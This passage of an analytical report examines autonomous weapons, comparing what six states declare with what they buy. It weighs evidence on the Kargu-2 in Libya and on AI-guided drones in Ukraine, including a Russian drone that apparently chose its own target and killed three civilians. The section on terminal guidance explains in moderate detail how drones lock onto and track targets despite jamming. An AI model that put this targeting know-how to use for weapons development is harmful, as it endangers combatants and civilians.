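The most cited case of an autonomous weapon attacking people rests on a few sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated during the fighting around Tripoli in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. According to the panel, operators had programmed the autonomous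 weapons to attack without a data link, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. It had photographs of the remains, and it treated the transfer as a Turkish violation of the embargo. But it did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 picked its own target, or any person killed by one, and it did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The passage also mentions larger armed drones and other loitering munitions alongside the Kargu-2, so a reader cannot tell which weapon hit which convoy.

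A drone without a data link might only be finishing a dive at a truck that an operator marked on the screen before losing contact, as drone B does. The word "find" suggests a drone that searches for its own targets, but it may repeat advertising by STM, which had promoted the Kargu-2 as having autonomous and manual modes and onboard machine learning.

After the passage made headlines worldwide in spring 2021, STM began to play down the drone's autonomy. Its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, and that its autonomy was for navigation and telling objects apart. STM had a commercial reason to stress autonomy in its brochures, and the headlines gave it a reputational reason to stress it less. The panel had no such stake, but its task was to trace weapons, and it had no access to the software or the crews'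 orders.

The Kargu-2 has reached the top of the evidence ladder as a weapon, but its autonomous use against people remains unproved. Claims that it carried out the first autonomous killing go beyond the evidence, as do claims that STM's denial proves it did not. Video from the drone with a record of the operator's commands could settle the question, but nobody has published either.

Turkey has also bought the drone for its own forces, and Turkish press reports in 2020 put the number at several hundred. In November 2025 Baykar announced that its uncrewed jet, the Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile. The test shows that the aircraft can find and hit another aircraft, but Baykar's account does not establish how much of the engagement a ground crew controlled.

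Turkey does not accept a duty of constant human control, so even the most damaging reading of the Libyan episode would not contradict its current stated position. That reading would mean Turkey broke the law by violating the arms embargo, but not that it broke a promise about autonomy.

### India

More information is public about India's purchases. Its defence ministry announces when the Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister chairs, accepts the need for a purchase. This stage is roughly equivalent to a budget request, since negotiation and a contract still have to follow. Companies and the press then report contracts and deliveries. In December 2025 the council accepted a need for loitering munitions for the artillery.

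The Nagastra-1, a small loitering munition made by an Indian explosives company, is one of India's best-documented programmes. The army ordered 480 and received the first 120 in 2024. The published specifications give a range of 15 kilometres when an operator steers it and 30 kilometres in "autonomous mode". In this mode, the drone appears to fly by satellite guidance to given coordinates beyond the range of its video link, so it would not select its own target.

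India is also using imported weapons with more autonomy. It bought the Harpy and the Harop from Israel. During four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India said it had struck air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan, and Pakistan displayed wreckage that it identified as Harops. The wreckage confirms that Harops were used in combat, but not that any drone selected a radar by itself, because the Harop's operator can choose the target.

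India's diplomacy is consistent with these purchases. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and in Geneva it warned against stigmatising the technology. India has an obvious reason to avoid restrictions on these weapons, because it faces two nuclear-armed neighbours, one of them a major drone producer.

India has been more willing to set standards at home. In October 2024 its armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, whose principles include reliability and transparency. India could claim that it tests for these qualities without accepting that other states have a right to check, which is close to the American position. Outsiders cannot verify how strictly its forces apply the framework to weapons.

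### Pakistan

Pakistan called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, earlier than almost any other government, and has kept pressing for binding rules. In November 2025 it was one of 44 states backing a working paper on the expert group's work, submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). None of the other five states in this section backed it.

Pakistan has built and bought armed drones for more than a decade. In September 2015 it announced the first strike by its own Burraq drone, which killed three people it described as militants near the Afghan border. It has since bought larger armed drones from China and Turkey. During the fighting of May 2025, India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places in one night, and that an initial examination of the wreckage pointed to the Turkish Songar drone. India had reason to stress the scale of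 the attack, so the number is weaker evidence than the wreckage.

These weapons are consistent with the treaty Pakistan wants. A crew flies the Burraq and chooses its targets, and the treaty would not ban remotely piloted drones. The closest evidence of a contradiction is a 2019 report that Ziyan was negotiating to sell its Blowfish to Pakistan. Negotiations are weaker evidence than a budget request, and no public record confirms a sale.

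Strategic interest may also explain Pakistan's position. India has a larger defence budget and technology industry, so it would probably give up more under a treaty that limited both countries. Pakistan's support could still be sincere, since governments often favour rules that suit them, but it might weaken if Pakistan obtained a useful autonomous weapon first.

Pakistan has the strictest declared position of the six states, but it is among the hardest for outsiders to check on whether it follows that position. It publishes no policy comparable to Germany's conditions or the Pentagon's directive, and because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it has no treaty duty under Article 36 to review its own weapons.

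### The six positions and programmes

The "gap" column compares each state's best-documented practice with its own declared position, so a state that has promised almost nothing can have no gap.

| State | Declared position | Best-documented programme | Rung reached | Gap between words and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ban only weapons with all five "unacceptable" features; keep weapons under human control | Atlas drone swarm | Test | Absent for the ban; undetermined for human control, which China has not defined |
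| Russia | No new limits; each state decides how humans keep control | Geran attack drones | Use in combat | Absent |
| Israel | Against stronger terms in Geneva and the 2026 resolution | Harpy radar hunter | Delivery, including exports to at least five countries | Absent |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding instrument; no constant human control required | Kargu-2 | Use in combat, in an unknown mode | Absent |
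| India | More deliberation; no stigma on the technology | Nagastra-1 loitering munition | Delivery | Absent |
| Pakistan | A binding treaty | Burraq armed drone | Use in combat, with a remote crew | Undetermined, because Pakistan publishes too little about its other drones |

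## What drones in Ukraine show

Outsiders judge most countries' autonomous weapons from tests, parades and brochures. In Ukraine, both armies use AI-guided drones every day and take apart those they recover from each other. Nearly all the evidence still comes from people who sell the drones, run the programmes or are fighting the side they describe, but it supports a fairly clear picture. In most AI-assisted attacks, a pilot picks the target and software only steers the drone to it. Both sides have also tried drones that choose their own targets, and a Russian one probably killed three civilians in July 2026.

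### Jamming and the hunt for pilots

The typical strike weapon of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Most need one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. Jammers fill those frequencies with noise and work best close to the target they protect, so the connection tends to fail in the last few hundred metres of the flight.

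Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, recorded that the team hit its intended target in 43 per cent of sorties, and put the share at 20 to 30 per cent if the flights it called off are included. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, quotes Jajcay as saying that ordinary FPVs were "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming", and argues that AI guidance largely solved this problem in the months after Jajcay left.

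Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Jammers cannot block the signal inside it, but the drone has to carry the spool and can fly only as far as the fibre reaches. Guidance software adds almost no weight and does not limit range, which helps explain why it spread alongside fibre.

Russia also formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian drone crews. In July 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told RBC-Ukraine that operators should be able to fly drones from any city in the country, and that autonomy would come after that (*AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*). Remote piloting keeps pilots away from the front but needs a working link. Autonomy removes that need, and if it extends to choosing targets, the pilot no longer makes that decision.

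Jamming of satellite signals separately affected navigation. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) relays a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk missiles navigated the same way in the 1980s. With this kind of AI, people still choose the targets.

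### From camera image to impact

An attack with terminal guidance starts like any other FPV attack. The pilot watches the video, searches the ground and flies towards a target, such as a truck. The pilot then places a marker over the truck on the screen and confirms the lock, and a small computer on the drone stores the part of the image inside the marker.

From then on, many times a second, the computer takes a new frame, looks near the truck's last position for the patch that most resembles the stored one, and measures how far that patch is from where it should be in the picture. It then sends the flight controller a correction. The truck grows and changes shape in the picture as the drone approaches, so the software keeps replacing the stored patch with a newer one. But if the truck passes behind a tree, the software may store a piece of the tree and follow that.

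None of these steps needs the radio link. When the drone drops behind a hill or enters jamming, the pilot's screen goes blank, but the onboard computer keeps working from the camera's picture. To hit a moving truck, the drone has to steer ahead of it. One simple method is to turn until the truck stays at the same angle while growing larger in the picture, because two objects that close on each other at a constant angle will collide.

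How far away a pilot can lock onto a target depends heavily on the camera. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a six-metre truck is about five pixels long at 400 metres and about nineteen at 100 metres. At 2,000 metres it is about one pixel long, so locking on from there requires a narrower field of view or a higher resolution, as well as better software.

The best-documented guidance module is the TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that it guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. At 100 km/h that takes 14 to 18 seconds, during which a pilot without a link cannot call the drone off. By summer 2025 NORDA Dynamics had reportedly extended the lock distance of its rival module, the Underdog, to 2,000 metres. Covering that distance at the same speed takes 72 seconds, which gives a civilian car, for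 example, more time to pull up next to the target.

Following a patch of pixels takes little computing power. The Molfar study says a board comparable to the Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized hobbyist computer, is enough. Finding and classifying targets takes more, because the software has to check the whole picture against categories it has learned. The study associates that task with more expensive modules such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

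UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* prices the TFL-1 module at $100, and by early 2026 other accounts put it at about $50. According to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*, a complete Vyriy-10 drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias, or roughly $450. If the same drone costs $350 without the module, adding it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by about 30 per cent, for example from 40 hits per hundred drones to 52.

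### Hit rates and who counted them

Most published hit rates far exceed that threshold, but few come from people who did the counting themselves and had no product to sell. The main sources are Kateryna Bondar's early-2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*; the US Army War College's online journal War Room (2025); and an interview that The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, gave to Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

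| Figure | Period | Who reported it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% of sorties hit, without AI guidance | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Jajcay, from the team's own flights | None in guidance products |
| From 10–20% to 70–80% with autonomy | Early 2025 (older estimate) | CSIS | Sells nothing, but relied on Ukrainian sources |
| 10 hits in 10 launches with the TFL-1 | 2025 | A trial with a front-line unit, through the press | The maker benefits from the publicity |
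| Strikes 2–4 times as effective with the TFL-1 | September 2025 | Azhnyuk | Sells the module |
| From 30–50% to about 80% with AI | October 2025 | War Room | Sells nothing, but did not run the drones |

The ten-out-of-ten trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because a module with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would score ten out of ten in about one trial in twenty. The trial also took place early, when the maker and the unit both had reason to pick suitable targets and careful pilots.

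Azhnyuk's multiplier and War Room's percentages cannot both hold across their full ranges, since four times 30 per cent is more than 100 per cent. They are easier to reconcile if their sources counted different things. A team that includes cancelled flights or drones lost to jamming on the way among its attempts starts from a much lower hit rate and so sees a bigger improvement. Jajcay's two figures differ by a factor of about two for this reason alone. Terminal guidance probably doubles the hit rate of an FPV under jamming, roughly, but nobody seems to have published the data needed for a more precise estimate.

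Moving targets were harder to hit. A soldier in the TFL-1 trials said the module could track one from 400 metres, but Euromaidan Press reported in 2025 that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit them. By spring 2026, according to Axe, AI-guided "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that fly up to about 240 kilometres behind the front, were steadily hitting Russian supply convoys. Axe's evidence includes videos that Ukrainian units chose to post, so it shows that such hits happen but not how often the drones miss.

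### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, which CSIS estimates was around half a per cent of its drone purchases. The numbers have since risen quickly. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract of about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That is roughly $1,500 a kit, at least fifteen times the price of a TFL-1, though Auterion's kit does more. NORDA Dynamics has delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules, though that figure probably comes from the company.

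DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules every month. If the figure is 30,000 a month and Ukraine builds about four million FPVs a year, roughly one in eleven leaves the factory with a TFL module. The share with any AI guidance must be higher, because other companies also sell modules and brigades fit some themselves.

The only official figure for middle-strike drones is a percentage increase. Fedorov, defence minister from January to July 2026, said that the ministry had contracted 300 per cent more of them (four times as many) in the first four months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Hell is beginning'* (2026). The increase is in the number of aircraft, and it is unclear how many of them had AI targeting when the ministry signed the contracts.

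### Who picks the target

In routine use, a pilot chooses a target and software completes the strike, as with drone B in the earlier comparison of definitions. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes the TFL-1 as striking "a target selected by the operator", and CSIS found that people still made the decisions to engage. In the War Room article, a pilot with the call sign Kasper accepts help with targeting, but only after a human has identified the threat.

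Ukrainian crews have a practical reason to keep humans in control, as well as any ethical one. In a March 2025 GZERO Media interview, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an analyst described a case in which recognition software labelled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

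Even so, the pilot can play only a small part in choosing the target. Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, found that AI in Ukrainian weapons was most useful for recognition, such as helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest. In an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, Мартищенко quotes a speaker who praises software that detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, even when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who locks onto that square has selected the target, so most definitions would not count the weapon as autonomous. But the software identified the target, and the pilot contributes mainly knowledge that the software lacks, such as where friendly troops are.

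Drones that choose from a class of targets in a set area, as drone A does, are used occasionally at most. In 2025 Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that the necessary capabilities all existed separately but nobody had combined them in one weapon. One interviewee, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, disagreed slightly and said both sides already had the combined capability but did not use it widely.

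Later reporting supports that judgement. In July 2026, after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had dismissed him, Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot, using it in strikes on occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Industry had not mass-produced it. A former minister has less reason than a salesman to invent such a test, and the admission is awkward for Ukraine's official position. But Fedorov supported the technology and was thinking of joining a company that makes it, and there is no public record of what the drones hit.

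Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has said that in a test around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. If it happened, it came two years before the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia. The claim rests on one person in the industry, and drones without a data link leave few operator logs or videos to check.

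### Interceptors, gun turrets and swarms

Ukraine began deploying human-piloted interceptor drones in August 2025, mainly against the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches by the thousands each month. Varenikova (2026) reports in the New York Times that interceptors with AI terminal guidance made dozens of hits between November and June. That is a tiny share of the drones Russia launched in that period, so Ukraine made most of its interceptions by other means.

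In April 2026 Fedorov said that interceptor drone crews had shot down targets from "hundreds and thousands of kilometers" away (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*, 2026). The crews control these drones remotely, which requires more communications than flying an ordinary drone. Even so, interception is a likely place for machines to take over target selection, because the targets are uncrewed, fast and easy to tell apart from most other things in the night sky.

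The same reasoning applies to gun turrets that fire at drones. The developers of the Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, say that its software finds the drone, works out how far ahead of it to aim and needs very little help from a person. In 2025 they put its price at about $150,000 and said that a prototype had shot down several Shaheds. Fedorov told Kramer that sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could replace most front-line infantry. Unlike anti-drone turrets, these would fire at people, some of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender. Fedorov described a goal, and there is little public evidence of turrets that select soldiers as targets by themselves.

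It is easy to overestimate how autonomous ground robots are. According to Newsday, Zelenskyy said that land drones had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including a successful attack without any soldiers. This means that no soldiers were at the scene, but operators can drive such vehicles by radio. On 2 December Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announced the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot, but the software being tested handled navigation.

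Drone swarms exist on a small scale. In 2025 a Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that their unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. A person approved the attack, and the drones coordinated which would drop a bomb and when. Ukrainian observers have also reported groups of Russian drones with coloured marks on their wings, apparently so that the drones can recognise each other by camera. Neither case comes close to hundreds of drones searching for targets together.

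### What Ukraine found inside Russian drones

In 2019, Russian publicity described the Lancet drone as able to find its own targets. Lancets that Ukraine later recovered carried a small Nvidia computer, and Russian videos from 2023 show a box closing on a vehicle before impact. This evidence is consistent with terminal guidance but does not establish that the drone searched for targets by itself.

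The V2U, which appeared on the Sumy front in 2025, is a stronger case. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin in the drone. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets. It also found only one satellite-navigation module, which suggests that the drone relies on its camera to navigate. But UNITED24 Media reports that an operator can take over by video through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. The hardware therefore allows both piloted and unpiloted attacks, and a wreck does not show which the crew used.

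Weeks later, a similar computer was found with an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed, the MS series. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) reports the agency's conclusion that the computer compares camera images with stored models and can choose targets automatically. But operators steered three MS drones through Starlink satellite terminals when the drones hit a moving train near Kharkiv in January 2026, according to The Observation Post, a newsletter that traces the drone's development.

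The next month SpaceX, which owns Starlink, and Ukraine's defence ministry blocked unregistered terminals from using the network over Ukraine. According to Ukrainian accounts, Russia began testing self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia in May. The sequence fits the Molfar study's explanation of Russian motives, though it does not prove a cause. Without a large satellite network or a chain of relays, Russia can hit fixed sites far behind the front, but it can hit moving ones only with weapons that find their own targets. The study adds that cheap drones in large numbers make up for software that is wrong a quarter of the time. This is true for the attacker, but the errors would endanger people near the wrong targets.

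Each kind of physical evidence supports a different conclusion. The Jetson module makes it very likely that the drone analyses images on board. If a drone also has no antenna and trails no fibre, nobody was steering it at the end, although it might have been flying to coordinates. Stored terrain pictures show how it navigated. Only the software can show whether it was trained to recognise and attack particular objects, and Ukraine has not published that software. The Molfar study found the cheap "Susanin" module in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, where it is used for visual navigation, so an onboard computer alone is weak evidence that a drone can recognise and attack targets.

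### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Bondar, of CSIS, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

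The forensic evidence here is stronger than usual. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules but no antennas. One module was unencrypted, so they could view its terrain images and examine code that listed the types of object to attack. Before this account appeared, TechRadar had cautioned that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya contained. New York Times reporters then photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin.

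The Russian news outlet Meduza (2026) noticed that the published photographs do not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The descriptions of the code come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in stricter chip controls and in showing Russian attacks at their worst. Russia is very probably testing drones that choose targets, given the similar wreckage from several attacks. The drone that killed the three probably chose the propane tanks itself, but this is less certain.

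It is harder to say whether the text that states adopted in Geneva two months later would cover this case. The text excludes weapons whose users have determined the specific target. Russia could argue that its crew did so by naming one gas station, and that picking a tank there was only a matter of aim, like targeting the engine of a chosen truck. But a gas station contains pumps, buildings, customers and tanks, and the software, not the crew, chose among them.

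The answer hardly changes how one should judge the attack, because a person chose the gas station. A gas station is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming at civilian objects in these tests.

### What Kyiv says and how it buys

According to the Small Wars Journal article, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. It has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role, though it has said little in Geneva. The article also states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which cannot be literally true because the defence ministry has certified the TFL-1, which works in that stage. The rule may be about the decision to attack, which the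 TFL-1 leaves to the pilot.

Fedorov's interviews are harder to reconcile with the official position. In May 2026, as defence minister, he told Kramer that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that have them. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, was more guarded and told an interviewer that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". In June he told Reuters that a single AI network would oversee the battlefield within three to five years (*Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, 2026). Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

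Whether the Crimean strikes contradict the official position depends on what "field" means. The Pentagon's directive does not count experiments as fielding, and by a similar definition Ukraine could test a self-targeting drone without fielding it. In the ordinary sense of the word, though, a weapon that hits real targets in a war has been fielded. It is unclear whether the policy will change under Fedorov's successor, Major General Yevhen Khmara, whom PBS names as the current minister. Fedorov said his dismissal could slow the overhaul but came too late to reverse it.

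Such a question would come up at few points in Ukrainian procurement. Brave1, a state platform set up in 2023, gives developers grants, helps them test their products and connects them with military units. The defence ministry then "codifies" a product, approving it for purchase with state money. Soldiers can also order weapons from an online marketplace that Fedorov promoted. By his own account, drones and other technological weapons rose from 60 to 90 per cent of weapons procurement while he was minister. He presented this as an achievement. The figure does not separate piloted drones from those with AI.

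A contract would have revealed little of the TFL-1's history. One front-line unit tried ten modules and asked for thirty more. The Fourth Law supplied the modules directly to combat brigades for several months in 2025 before it and the drone maker Vyriy announced, in September, mass production of a drone with the module built in. In April 2026 the ministry codified another existing drone, the UB60D, with the TFL-1. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that this opened the way to large-scale procurement. The Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with a range of 40 kilometres, followed in July and could be ordered within months of the start of the joint project.

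This is roughly the reverse of the evidence ladder. Crews first used the function in combat, then brigades bought it in small lots, and the large orders that an outsider might notice came last. A researcher counting Ukraine's drone contracts in mid-2025 would have found hundreds of thousands of ordinary FPVs but missed those to which brigades had added a computer for $100.

Software makes the timing even harder to follow. The fifth generation of the Underdog's software increased its lock distance. If that version runs on modules already at the front, a brigade's old drones gained the extra distance without the brigade buying anything new.

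So far, turning drone B into drone A has usually meant fitting a more powerful computer, which costs a few hundred dollars and leaves evidence in the wreckage. The Fourth Law is developing neural networks that recognise objects on very cheap hardware. If they work well enough, the same board could follow a truck that a pilot has marked or look for one by itself, and the wreckage might no longer show which kind of drone it was.

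## Why words and purchases diverge

Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select their own targets, but its former defence minister says it has tested one in strikes on Crimea. No such admission exists for the United States, Germany, China, Russia or Pakistan. Five explanations could account for the differences between what governments say about autonomy and what they buy. The simplest, that governments buy what their own definitions allow, covers most cases, partly because some of the definitions are so loose. Fear of being the only one to hold back better explains the European governments that ask for strict rules while they arm.

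| Explanation | What it predicts | Fits best | Fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no gap | Purchases stay within the published definition | United States | Ukraine |
| Declarations are cheap talk | Statements are popular and vague, and do not affect purchases | China | Russia |
| States arm in case others reject a rule | Threatened states ask for rules and buy weapons at the same time | Germany | United States |
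| Ministries act separately | Diplomats promise more restraint than the military does | Ukraine, weakly | Germany |
| Technology drifts | New functions reach troops before any policy covers them | Ukraine | United States |

### Purchases within the definition

A government that opposes "fully autonomous" weapons and then buys a drone that only finishes a pilot's strike has kept its word. Critics who accuse it of a contradiction are often using a broader definition than the government did. If differing definitions explain the gap between words and purchases, each state should be buying only weapons that its published definition allows, and the definition should predate the purchases. A later definition could have been written to allow a weapon the government already wanted.

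The United States passes both tests. The Pentagon wrote its core definition in 2012, long before it asked for $54.6 billion for drones, and that definition covers drone A, the tank hunter. Its policy permits such weapons after a review, and there is no public evidence that it has skipped a required one. Russia also passes, but it has promised so little that any purchase would be consistent with its promises. China's proposed ban leaves out every weapon it is known to have, so outsiders can learn little about its restraint from its compliance. The ban Germany supports allows its new drones, but it is not yet clear whether crews will meet the ban's conditions for human control. Pakistan publishes too little for anyone to apply the tests.

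Ukraine fits worst, since its position survives only if strikes on real targets count as experiments.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and bind nobody. In the strongest version of this explanation, a government can win approval by calling for human control while its armed forces buy what they would have bought anyway. If so, the statements should be popular and vague, and purchases should not change with them.

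Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the classic model. Suppose a government knows how much human control it will keep over its weapons, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. Other governments want to match that level, but the first government wants them to keep 10 points more control than it does. If they believed exact figures, it would overstate its own by 10, so they cannot believe exact figures.

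A government that wants others 10 points above its own figure can credibly tell them, at most, whether that figure is below or above 30. Others respond to "below" with 15 and to "above" with 65, the averages of 0–30 and 30–100. A government at exactly 30 wants them at 40, which is equally far from both responses. One at 20 wants them at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it does better by admitting "below". If a government wanted others 25 or more points above itself, its statements would carry no information. A phrase as vague as "human control" may therefore be about as much as a partly trusted government can convey.

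Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make their promises easier to believe. They can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by spending in advance, for example by mobilising troops. CSET applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and counted votes in multilateral bodies as a way of tying hands, which would mean that a UN vote is not cheap talk.

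How far a government's vote limits what it buys depends on whether anyone punishes it for going back on that vote. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to adversaries when the country gained from it. They also point out that a sincere promise may not outlast the people who made it. Germany's debate over its first attack drones gives some support to their doubt about voters, since it was mostly about whether the drones worked and who had invested in one of the makers.

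China fits this explanation best. It calls for a ban that would not require it to give up any known weapon, and its defence ministry promised human control without defining it, while criticising the United States. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the human role. Human Rights Watch once listed 30 countries that had called for a ban since 2013, including China but not the United States or Russia. But even China fits imperfectly, because in November 2025 it abstained on a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons that 156 states supported, when a yes vote would have been popular and would have committed it to almost nothing.

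Russia is the worst fit for the idea that states declare what wins approval, because it repeatedly takes unpopular positions. In 2023 one of its diplomats acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, then said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States and Russia could easily have won approval by voting for it, but they opposed it.

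Pakistan's call for a treaty is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether it is sincere until Pakistan has a useful autonomous weapon to give up.

### Arming in case others do

A government may sincerely want a common rule and still arm, because it cannot be sure that others will accept the rule or keep it. The result is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that states will often give up the ability to cheat if others do, but keep it otherwise. On this view, buying drones and asking for a treaty are parts of one policy, and we should expect the most threatened states to do both.

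Jervis used two games to describe the problem. In a stag hunt, every side prefers mutual restraint and arms only out of fear that someone else will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the others hold back, so even a state that trusts the others is tempted to arm. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma states also need a reason not to cheat, such as the prospect of dealing with the same states again.

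*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" between setting responsible limits and falling behind their adversaries. If European governments mean what they say in Geneva, their situation with each other is closer to a stag hunt, though they may be in a prisoner's dilemma with Russia.

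Fear can also distort planning. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in which an officer compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. Building looked safer because, although it cost money, it never left Britain worse off than Russia. The officer left out the outcome in which neither built. A defence ministry that asks only what happens if a rival gets self-targeting drones first also leaves out the outcome in which neither side gets them.

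Drones probably make the dilemma worse. Jervis thought peaceful states could recognise each other if defensive weapons differed from offensive ones. He also thought an attacker's purchases would usually give warning, because they take time and are hard to hide. The German brigade in Lithuania could use loitering munitions to stop invading tanks or to start an attack. A software update that lets those drones pick targets could take far less time than building a tank, and a neighbour would have little chance of seeing it.

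Germany fits this explanation well. It said at the Geneva talks that it was ready to negotiate, and it is sending its first loitering munitions to the brigade stationed closest to Russia. Ukraine also fits. It signed the responsible-AI document in A Coruña in February 2026, and it is fighting Russia, which tests drones that choose targets.

The United States is the hardest case to explain. The Pentagon already requires safeguards similar to those that American diplomats reportedly removed from the September text. A state bound by its own rules should welcome the same rules for its rivals, since it would give up nothing and they might have to give up something. If American officials feared that Russia and China would sign and cheat, one would expect them to ask for ways to detect cheating, but in Geneva they proposed voluntary exchanges of practice.

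### Foreign and defence ministries

Diplomats succeed by reaching agreements, while procurement officers succeed by delivering weapons that work. They have separate budgets and superiors, and procurement is far more secretive. The two could therefore pursue different policies for years without anyone intending to deceive. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describe a "growing gap" between diplomat-led UN talks, which concentrate on limits, and the work of armed forces, which concentrate on using AI effectively. The REAIM summits brought both groups together to connect their work, but attendance by the major powers is shrinking.

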